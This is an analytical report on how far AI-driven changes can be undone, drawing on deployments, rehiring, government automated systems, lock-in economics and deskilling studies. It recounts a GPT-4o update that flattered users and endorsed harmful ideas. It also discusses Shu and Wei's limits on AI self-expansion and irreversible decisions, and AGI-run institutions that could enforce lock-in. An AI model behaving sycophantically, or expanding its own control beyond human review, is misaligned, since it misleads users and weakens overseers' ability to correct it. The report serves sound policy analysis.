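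The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory testing has fixed costs, which a rich company can bear more easily than a new company just reaching the frontier. The waiting period does little to protect a leader, which has to hold back its best model while the others catch up. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, while Amodei recommends at least 60 for everyone, which suggests that the company finds the delay a disadvantage. An official could also accept the principles and let somebody else set the numbers.

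Sacks's alternative does not fully deal with irreversible harm. Liability deters a company only up to what the company can pay, and it does nothing for people whom money cannot compensate. If the health service's supplier had to pay for every missed tumour, it would have good reason to fix the system but no reason to make sure that the service still employed people who could detect tumours without it.

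### Which proposals buy an option?

A delay helps if people can learn or build something during it and then act on the result. Otherwise, they face the same decision later, no better prepared. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver must stop. Slowing down would help if the driver could see the edge in time to brake, so the value of slowing AI development depends on how far ahead anyone can see the danger.

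On its own, the waiting period mostly postpones the use of a new AI model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay in their model is short because research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If nobody examines the new AI model during the 60-day wait, its developer will do on day 61 what it would have done on day one. The wait creates an option to stop the AI model if testers examine it and have the power to block its use, so the rules on testing matter more than the number of days.

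Anthropic's 14-day wait is closer to postponement. The company may learn something, since it can still use the new model for safety and security work, but Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and Anthropic can drop it. The six-week delay is more like an option, because Amodei says he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic says the delay also helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But the delay preserves a choice for Anthropic, and society gets little from that if a rival trains a similar model in the meantime.

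The capability thresholds would create a real option if regulators could measure capability and safety well enough to enforce them. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a fixed date, a threshold would hold a model back until its developer had made it safer.

The July letter is the clearest attempt to preserve this option, since the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development without having to decide now whether to do it. Others would start with more modest measures. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends reporting requirements and whistleblower protection to build up governments' knowledge of frontier AI without putting large barriers in the way of innovation. These measures would impose little burden and could be repealed if the danger proved small. The tools that the signatories wanted would be more burdensome, and the option to slow development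 won't be available until those tools exist and some government is willing to use them.

Lifland's pause would preserve the option to reverse course if it led to an agreement with China, and he says what the United States should do if there is no agreement. In that case, the United States would have used up part of its lead and would still face the same race.

All these proposals are about frontier models. During any pause, a health service that already has a system good enough to read scans could keep giving it more of them, while another year of medical students chose other specialties over radiology.

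## Which AI-driven changes can be undone, and in what sense?

Reversibility is a matter of degree, so for AI already in use, the important question is how much of the change people can undo. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) of Delft University of Technology draws on the nuclear histories of India, France and the United States. Bergen argues that a technology is reversible if a society can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its unwanted results, which include new institutions and ways of thinking as well as physical waste.

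From 2016, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system sent thousands of people demands for money they did not owe and left them to prove they did not owe it. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system ran for nearly four years before the government stopped it, and that some people lost their housing. The government later repaid money it had wrongly collected, but it could not restore the time people had lost.

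In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" was taking calls. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, and in August the bank admitted an "error" and reversed the cuts, as Information Age reported. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union welcomed the result but warned that the fight to stop the bank replacing people with machines was far from over. By the union's account, the bank had reversed these job cuts but had not given up automation.

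Undoing can also be more or less complete. In a study of how countries plan to bury radioactive waste, Bergen ranks four ways of doing it:

1. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surroundings recover by themselves.
2. Reconstruction also removes the source, but people then have to rebuild what it damaged.
3. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it.
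4. Compensation pays the victims when even containment fails.

Bergen thinks designers should aim for the methods at the top of the list and use the lower ones only for what is left. Burying waste is containment, and once engineers have sealed the tunnels, it is hard to switch to a better method.

A better repair can also make a technology harder to stop. Bergen's example is a process that would shorten the life of radioactive waste but require a large new industry. Similarly, the health service could use a newer AI system to re-read ten years of scans and find many of the missed tumours faster than any available group of doctors could, but it would then depend on AI to correct readings as well as to make them.

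Bergen's conditions do not specify what a society has to restore. With AI, it may have to restore an earlier system, jobs, a public procedure or knowledge of what has changed, and the obstacles differ in each case.

### Physical and technical reversal

Physical and technical reversal removes a system or restores its previous version. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it too flattering and too quick to agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT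 had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This rollback was about as easy as withdrawing a widely used AI model can be. OpenAI controlled the servers, had kept the earlier version and acted before anyone had built much around the new one. Even so, the rollback restored only the model. The update had encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful ideas. If it persuaded someone to leave a job or a marriage, the rollback did not reverse that decision.

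OpenAI could not have withdrawn the update if it had published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the episode. A developer can take down the download page and release a corrected version, but anyone who already has a copy can choose whether to replace it. A regulator's order that the developer delete the model would remove only the developer's copies. Shu and Wei contrast AI with nuclear energy, whose spread depended on physical plants and specialised staff. Copying a model costs very little, so governments have no similar bottleneck at which to stop its spread.

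The remaining option is containment. Cloud companies can refuse to host a dangerous model, and organisations can strengthen whatever it might be used to attack. Most people will stop using the model as newer ones appear, but that does not help if the danger comes from a few people with a particular use in mind.

Publishing a model's weights moves the power to reverse course from the developer to the users. Someone who dislikes an update to an open-weight model can keep running last year's version, whereas ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI to restore the old GPT-4o. This shift might be good for a chatbot that flatters people, but it would be very bad for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single user who refused to give up the model could be enough to cause a disaster.

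### Economic reversal

When a firm gives work back to people after handing it to AI, the reversal is economic. The Commonwealth Bank was able to do this because it changed its mind within weeks, while the 45 employees were still there. According to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the employees could keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, said the weeks they spent worrying about paying their bills had already done damage.

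Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further before reversing course. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* describes its experience as a warning to Indian call centres.

In February 2024, according to the 2026 study, Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which the company said was the work of 700 full-time agents. By May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had admitted that the drive to save money had led to "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people again for disputes, complicated cases and customers who ask for a human. This gave customers back the option of talking to a person, but the earlier jobs did not return. Klarna kept AI on routine questions, and the new agents work remotely on flexible terms that the company compared to Uber's. Klarna's total headcount had meanwhile fallen from 5,500 to 3,400,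 according to Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs.

Some apparent reversals are really changes of direction. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers in three years, some of them former employees. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Ford kept the tools, and its AI inspection system now runs in 33 plants. The company rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a leading survey of new-car quality, and its managers credit the mix of experience and AI.

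Estimates of how common rehiring is range from 5 to 68 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. In February 2026, Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources staff who had carried out layoffs in the past year. People Matters reported that, among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7 per cent had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles and 35.6 per cent more than half. According to The HR Digest, nearly a third said that bringing the roles back had cost more than cutting them had saved. Robert Half, a recruitment company, found that three in ten employers had cut positions after adopting AI and later restored them. Both firms sell services to companies that change their workforce, so they have some commercial interest in the subject.

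The lowest figure comes from an analysis of payroll-style records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, reported in Axios' *“Boomerang” hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). Former employers rehired about 5.3 per cent of the people they had laid off for any reason. A company can refill a role without taking back the person who held it. Forrester, a research firm, expects most companies to refill such jobs with cheaper workers abroad, according to TechSpot. That may fully reverse the change for a customer, but it does nothing to reverse it for the person who lost the job.

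We can learn little from these figures about what would happen if AI did the work well. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm that gives each task to a person or to AI, whichever is cheaper after allowing for the risk of mistakes. Once AI becomes cheaper in this model, the task never goes back to a person unless something else changes, such as workers' skills, the risks of AI or the law. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the firm always picks the cheaper option, but it helps to explain the rehiring. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank went back to people because AI had turned out worse than they expected. A firm whose AI met expectations would have no commercial reason to go back, even if its former staff could still do the work and society would be better off if they did.

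### Institutional reversal

When a government automates a decision, it also changes who makes it, what evidence counts and how people can appeal. Institutional reversal restores the earlier procedure or sets up another that people can hold to account. Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab found 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Many used simpler software than today's AI, but they still took over or guided official decisions.

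Governments had already put 31 of the 61 into use. They cancelled another nine after a trial and three during development, and the remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums in advance, mostly on facial recognition. The researchers recorded as many reasons as applied to each case:

- doubts within government about whether the system worked, in 31 cases
- criticism or protest by civil society groups, in 26
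- critical reporting in the media, in 24
- legal action, in 19

Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 cancellations followed a government review or legal challenge. Officials did reverse course, but often only after outsiders had spent a lot of time and money pressing them to do so.

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud for two years, then stopped under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017 the state legislature required officials to make fraud findings manually. The institutional reversal succeeded, since a human procedure replaced the automated one and the law protected it. But the new procedure applied only to later claimants, so it could not help people whom wrongful accusations had already driven into bankruptcy.

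Indiana had a harder time reversing course than Michigan. Its automated welfare system wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, health cover and other benefits. Michigan's reversal depended on whether someone had the authority to restore the old procedure, but Indiana officials also had to get out of a contract made when they expected the system to work. The state and the supplier sued each other in a long and expensive court battle.

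### Epistemic reversal

To reverse a change, people must be able to find out what changed. They need records of the earlier state, knowledge that does not come from the AI system, and someone independent enough to compare the two. Epistemic reversal means recovering that knowledge.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg kept the option of reversing course when its police tried out PRECOBS, a system for predicting crime. The state asked independent reviewers to evaluate the system, and their findings informed its decision to stop using it in 2019. OpenAI was less well prepared when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. It had not announced the update, its release notes said too little, and it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. Users and staff could notice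 the problem within days partly because the change was sudden, and the same drift over two years would have been much harder to recognise.

Governments never kept a record for many of their systems. Redden and colleagues classed most facial recognition bans as advance measures, but they warn that police in some of those cities may already have tried the technology through the company Clearview AI. Most of the governments they studied had no public register of automated systems, and journalists were often the first to reveal that a system existed. A city cannot reopen cases that relied on a facial match if nobody recorded the match. The 61 cancellations also do not show how often governments reverse course, because without records no one knows how many systems stayed in use.

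Sometimes the knowledge cannot be recovered. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use different words in about 40 languages, and stopped updating it in 2024 because AI-generated text had polluted its sources. The figures up to 2021 survive, so researchers can still see how people wrote before chatbots. They cannot fill in the later years, because they can no longer tell whether a person or an AI wrote much of the text. The health service could also lose its baseline by deleting old scans to save storage or by keeping only the AI system's readings.

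### Shu and Wei's three boundaries

One response to changes that are hard to undo is to keep AI away from them. Shu and Wei's limits would do this for irreversible decisions, such as using weapons, shutting down critical infrastructure and issuing binding legal judgements, and for critical resources, such as computing clusters and capital accounts. Their limit on self-expansion is looser, because an AI's authority to increase its own powers may still grow up to a fixed rate without outside approval.

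They offer a theorem to show that these boundaries keep people in charge even if nobody can prove that the AI is always right. They calculate the "control mass" of a person, institution or AI by multiplying the rate at which it makes decisions, the average impact of those decisions, how widely they take effect, and the share that take effect without any real chance of outside reversal. Whoever has the most control mass governs the system. According to the theorem, an AI that respects all three boundaries will always have less control mass than the leading human institution.

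The proof does not establish this. Suppose an AI makes a million minor decisions a day, each with an impact of 0.001 and affecting one person, and half of them take effect without real review. Its control mass is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.5 = 500. A ministry that makes ten decisions a day with full authority, each with an impact of 10 and affecting one person, has a control mass of 100. If each of the AI's decisions would be easy to reverse and it controls no critical resources or powers over its own expansion, it has crossed none of the boundaries but has five times the ministry's control mass.

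Limiting how fast an AI's authority to expand itself may grow does not cap the total either, since small increases can add up without limit. Where the boundaries do constrain the AI, the proof assumes that people must authorise irreversible decisions, release critical resources and approve expansion. If control means having the final say over those matters, the theorem is true but is little more than a restatement of that assumption.

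The boundaries may still be good rules without the theorem. If Michigan had followed the first one, no claimant would have faced a finding of fraud until an official had made it, which is roughly what the legislature later required. Shu and Wei also insist that human approval has to be real, and suggest checking this by measuring how often people override AI decisions. A falling rate could mean that the AI has improved or that its reviewers have stopped paying attention, so someone would also have to check a sample of the decisions independently.

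The harder problem is choosing which decisions to list as irreversible. Shu and Wei define irreversibility by the expected cost of reversal, which officials would have to know in advance. Their boundaries also restrict only what AI may do, so they would not have covered people's decisions to publish model weights, dismiss staff and sign Indiana's contract.

| Kind of reversal | What it restores | A case that succeeded | A case that failed or is impossible | What sets the limit |
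|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and technical | The earlier system, or none | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about a day | Nobody can recall published weights | Who holds the copies, and whether anyone kept the old version |
| Economic | Work done by people | The Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts within weeks | Klarna hired again, but on different terms and for only part of the work | Whether going back pays, and whether the workers are still there |
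| Institutional | An accountable procedure | Michigan returned fraud findings to officials | Indiana's contract tied it to a system that did not work | Legal authority, contracts and the effort of challenging a system |
| Epistemic | Knowledge of what changed | Independent reviewers assessed PRECOBS before Baden-Württemberg stopped using it | No one can complete the wordfreq record after 2021 | Whether someone kept independent records from before the change |

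## Why does reversal cost more as a technology spreads?

If the Commonwealth Bank had reversed its job cuts ten years later, after every other bank had also brought in voice bots, it would have had to find people who still knew the work and customers still willing to wait on hold for them. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why a technology that gets ahead becomes hard to displace. The extreme case is *lock-in*, a state that a society is very unlikely to leave, either because leaving costs too much or because those who could leave choose not to.

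### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model comes from the economist Brian Arthur, whose *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) starts with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the winner need not be the better one. Once the habit has formed, a small payment to individual drivers will not persuade them to change sides.

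In the model, people take turns, in random order, replacing an outdated machine with technology A or B. Each person's payoff is their own taste for the technology plus a gain for every earlier adopter, since a technology often improves as more people use it. A person with tastes *a* for A and *b* for B compares *a* + *r* × *n*(A) with *b* + *r* × *n*(B), where *r* is the gain per earlier adopter and *n* is the number of earlier adopters of each technology.

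Suppose a new adopter prefers technology A to B by 10 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for her. Once B leads by 30 adopters, she will choose A only with a subsidy of at least 20 units. If B leads by 100, she needs at least 90. Each adopter added to B's lead raises the required subsidy by 1 unit.

Now suppose that half the population prefers A by 10 and the other half prefers B by 10. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead wanders back and forth like a running count of coin tosses. After about 120 choices on average, one technology gets more than 10 ahead. Even people who prefer the other then start choosing it, and its lead grows with every choice. If the fans of B preferred it by only 5, A would win about two times in three, but the outcome would still depend on chance.

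A government subsidy can switch the whole market to a rival technology if it is large enough to overcome the leader's advantage, but a smaller one changes nothing. Arthur advises governments to intervene early, when a small subsidy can have a large effect. But officials know least at that stage about which technology deserves support, so the model amounts to a quantitative version of Collingridge's dilemma.

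Expectations can also make reversal harder. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, notes that people may choose a technology because they expect others to choose it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If medical students had believed him and avoided radiology, the shortage would have pushed hospitals towards AI whether or not it read scans better.

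Arthur shows that lock-in is not inevitable, since two technologies can share the market indefinitely if the gains from further adoption level off. The subsidy of 90 also applies only to one person who switches alone. When the gain comes from sharing a standard with other people, a group that switches together keeps it. If 150 people use B and 50 use A, and all the B users switch to A on the same day, everyone is better off, including those who prefer B. Sweden did something similar in 1967, when the whole country changed from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night. A law can therefore break a lock-in that no affordable subsidy could, provided that the number of other users is the only thing keeping people from switching.

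### Investments, routines and vested interests

The economic historian Paul David listed three conditions for path dependence: the parts of the system have to fit together, a common technique is cheaper for everyone, and the investment is hard to recover. The survey *Path Dependence* illustrates these with railways. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. A company that wanted to change its gauge later had to persuade its neighbours as well as re-lay its track.

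Sunk investment alone can make it unprofitable to abandon a technology, even after the conditions that led to its adoption have gone. Suppose a hospital's radiologists cost £6 a scan, while an AI system would cost £3 a scan to install and £4 to run. The hospital keeps its radiologists. Then the AI's running cost falls to £2, bringing its total cost to £5, so the hospital switches and the radiologists leave. If the running cost later climbs back to £4, the hospital will not switch back, because it has already paid for the installation and would now have to spend, say, £4 a scan on recruiting and training radiologists as well as £6 on reading. The AI's running cost would have to pass £10 before a return paid off. Economists use the term *hysteresis* for this kind of effect, which persists after its cause is removed.

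The same thing is happening on a much larger scale with data centres. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that world demand for them could grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 by 2030. Once owners have paid for a data centre, they will keep it in use at any price that covers its running costs. But its chips wear out or become obsolete within years, so this incentive weakens unless someone keeps reinvesting.

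Organisations have their own kind of sunk investment. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's information channels and codes to durable equipment. People also rely on shared expectations to coordinate without anyone directing them. In a hospital that has used AI for ten years, the referral forms, shift patterns and appointment lengths would all depend on results arriving within minutes. None of these would appear in the contract with the supplier, but the hospital would have to change all of them to go back to working without AI.

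Law and politics can also make reversal harder. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are, because laws bind people who never agreed to them, those who hold power can use it to gain more, and the designers of institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. If a court came to treat the AI's error rate as the standard of proper care, a doctor who read a scan unaided might be negligent. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a large system gathers people and organisations with a stake in its survival. As the system ages, it becomes harder for society to shape and has more influence on society. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, combines these ideas to explain why economies stay with fossil fuels when better technologies appear to exist, and argues that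 the technology and its institutions developed together.

These causes need different remedies. A coordinated switch solves the problem created by the number of users, but it does not train radiologists or compensate suppliers. People who profit from the system will also vote and lobby against the switch.

### The dispute over QWERTY

For decades, the main example of harmful lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard. David argued in 1985 that QWERTY was inferior to the layout August Dvorak designed in the 1930s, but persisted because typists learned the layout that offices had and offices bought the machines that typists had learned to use. He repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout would recover the cost within ten days of starting.

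The evidence that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY is poor. In a 1944 US Navy test described in MIT's *The Dvorak Keyboard*, 14 typists needed an average of 52 hours of training on the new layout to regain their old speed. Earle Strong later ran a test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, and his typists took 100 hours, according to *Dvorak keyboard layout*. He then gave a matched group the same kind of extra training on QWERTY, a fairer comparison because practice makes any typist faster, and found no advantage for Dvorak. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the record and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse.

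Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and argue that QWERTY was a clever design, not an accident of history. On early typewriters, neighbouring typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Galbraith and Kay report that typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would require two neighbouring bars in a row 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is less damaging to Arthur than they suggest, since his 1983 paper already explained that QWERTY's inventor had chosen it to prevent jams. Arthur's complaint was that the layout stayed in use after the reason for it had gone. Computer keyboards do not jam, so the count cannot show whether today's typists would do better with another layout.

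In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis ask what would have to be true for a lock-in to be a costly mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with VHS, the video format that beat its rival Beta:

- **First degree:** the two formats were equally good, so chance picked the winner and nobody lost by it.
- **Second degree:** Beta turned out to be better, but nobody could have known that when buyers made their choice. The result is regrettable, but the choice was reasonable.
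- **Third degree:** people could have known that Beta was better and had a workable way to choose it, or everyone would gain from switching today and a workable way to switch exists, but it does not happen.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable mistakes as market failures, and they think such mistakes are hard to find. They also dispute that Beta was better than VHS. If organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, they say, staying put is efficient. In a later article on FindLaw, they reserve the word "lock-in" for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching is not expensive.

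By this standard, the health service's dependence on its AI system might not be a mistake, since nobody knew in the first year that the system would miss a rare cancer. But the service knew that its knowledge was incomplete, and it could have put a value on keeping some radiologists in practice. If keeping them would have cost less than the option was worth, letting them go was an avoidable mistake at the time, even if the system had turned out to be excellent. The three degrees are useful for deciding whether a better policy was available. They are little help in judging how hard it is to go back, because a mistake that nobody could have foreseen can be as expensive to undo as an avoidable one.

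### When careful users have to follow the rest

Arthur's adopters benefit from each other, because the technology gets better as it spreads. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts his model to a case in which the results can get worse. People who use AI at work range from those who rebuild every argument for themselves to those who accept what the AI gives them with little or no checking. Hila writes the payoff from delegating as

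*U* = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take and *r* is Arthur's gain from doing what others do. Quality may rise at first, but beyond some threshold it falls, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at judging the output.

Suppose *C* is 2 and *r* is 0.1. If 20 people delegate and quality is 8, each gets 4 + 2 = 6. If 60 people delegate and quality falls to 4, each gets 2 + 6 = 8. Delegating has become more attractive to each user even though the quality of the work has halved.

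Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. A lawyer who checks every citation in a draft takes longer than a colleague who does not, and if clients come to expect the colleague's speed, she must stop checking or lose the work. Everyone might prefer that all lawyers check, but each lawyer gains by skipping the checks whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Hila thinks institutions can prevent lock-in by changing the incentives with disclosure rules, audits and penalties, or a stubborn minority who care about understanding or accuracy can keep the rest from delegating completely.

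The model is purely theoretical, and its conclusions depend mostly on its assumptions. It requires quality to fall as use spreads, whereas AI models have so far improved quickly. A more likely danger may be that the output gets better on average while fewer people can spot the remaining errors.

### What withdrawal has cost so far

Researchers have measured the effects of withdrawing AI in only a few cases, most of them lasting days. The earliest was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began using software that gets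 around internet blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban slowed experienced programmers on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

This is a low baseline, because ChatGPT was four months old, nobody had yet reorganised a company around it, and determined programmers could still get it. Outages are a similar test that is harder to get around. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that investors had come to rely on it. But someone who expects the service back by the evening may just wait, so outages are weak evidence of how hard it would be to do without AI for years.

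By 2026 programmers had become more reluctant to work without AI. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had been running an experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In February 2026 it reported that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, although METR was paying them $50 an hour. In Arthur's terms, the subsidy was no longer large enough. These developers could presumably still program unaided, so their reluctance reflects how much time they expected to lose and how much they disliked losing it, rather than any loss of skill.

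Also in February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using the models of Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies were to stop at once, but the Defense Department and others that relied more heavily on the models got six months. Reuters reported that the State Department moved its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. In March a federal judge blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit went ahead, so the six months reflect only the government's estimate of how long replacement would take. The difference between days and months still fits the theory, since a chatbot that staff consult is much easier to replace than a model that other systems depend on.

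Even the quick swap only replaced one company's AI with another's. Competition among suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them, which helps if a supplier raises its prices or its model turns out to be unsafe, but it doesn't preserve the ability to work without AI. It may weaken that ability, because an agency that can always find another supplier has less reason to keep people who could do the work themselves.

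### Lock-in by enforcement

In all these cases, people stay with a technology because leaving is expensive, but they might also stay because someone with enough power prevents them from leaving. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, would let someone do this for extremely long periods. They say that a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. A society can therefore keep changing after it is locked in, as long as the range of its possible long-run futures has narrowed.

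Finnveden and colleagues argue in three steps that AGI could allow an institution to last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. First, AGI would make it possible to store a detailed set of goals without loss, because digital error correction can preserve the information and copies in many places can protect it from accidents. Second, an institution could use AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully. If the systems drifted as they learned, the institution could ask an unchanged copy of the original to judge a difficult case, or ask many copies and follow the majority. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could stop anyone from building a rival. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that the problem of making AI systems pursue the intended goals has been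 solved.

The philosopher Will MacAskill adds to the list of mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Some would give people more control over the future. Besides using AGI-run institutions, rulers might live indefinitely, choose the values of the beings who come after them, or alter their own minds so that their views never change. Others would remove what has upset rulers' plans in the past. A society that had already made every important discovery would face no new inventions, a single world power would face no rivals, and weapons that favoured defenders would leave the existing powers secure.

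The obvious objection is that history has been in constant flux and no regime has ever lasted. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, inventions upset the balance of power or foreigners invaded, and AGI could remove each of these causes. Past flux is therefore weak evidence about a world without those causes, but it doesn't follow that anyone could remove all of them at once. The roulette comparison presupposes that someone could, since a ball settles only because friction slows it and nobody spins the wheel again.

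MacAskill also argues that lock-in can happen in steps. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the regime would have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps, which would keep it in power for more than 10,000 years. But at that constant rate, it would almost certainly fall eventually. To last indefinitely, it would have to make each step much safer than the one before.

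Opponents would also have time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios of AI risk for including only feedback that makes matters worse and ignoring how people would resist once they saw what was coming. The same criticism applies to escape velocity, at least in its early steps, when rivals and citizens still have some power. Wei Dai raised a different objection in a reply to Finnveden and colleagues. An institution might preserve its goals perfectly and still go astray, because one of its AI systems might come up with a persuasive but mistaken argument about what those goals require. Finnveden broadly agreed. An institution could protect itself by forbidding such reasoning, but then it couldn't correct any mistake in its original goals.

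Arthur's remedies don't work against this kind of lock-in. Subsidies and coordinated switching help people who want to leave and are free to do so, but an enforced order fails only if its rulers relent or someone overpowers them. How much people can still change depends greatly on what the order enforces. Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could preserve the goal of keeping future decisions democratic, among others. An institution that enforced only this goal would stop people from giving up the vote but let them change almost anything else, including how they use AI.

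## Can people take back work they have handed to AI?

A hospital may have the money and the legal right to stop using an AI system but lack people who can do the work. *Deskilling* happens when someone leaves a task to AI for so long that her skill at it decays. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, the remedy, simple in principle, is to start practising again. But a trainee who never learned the skill needs a teacher.

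People who do badly without AI may still be able to relearn the work. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and then relearned them in less time than they had first taken him. A radiologist who is out of practice might get back to her old standard within weeks, so a poor result on her first day without AI is weak evidence that the hospital cannot go back. To learn whether people recover their skills, researchers would have to take the AI away and keep testing the same people, which they have hardly begun to do.

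### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

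The doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off, but their patients had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took patients from their waiting lists instead, doing almost twice as many procedures as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline in detection, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, which critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

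The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by thirteen Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they had stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that the deskilling seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI.

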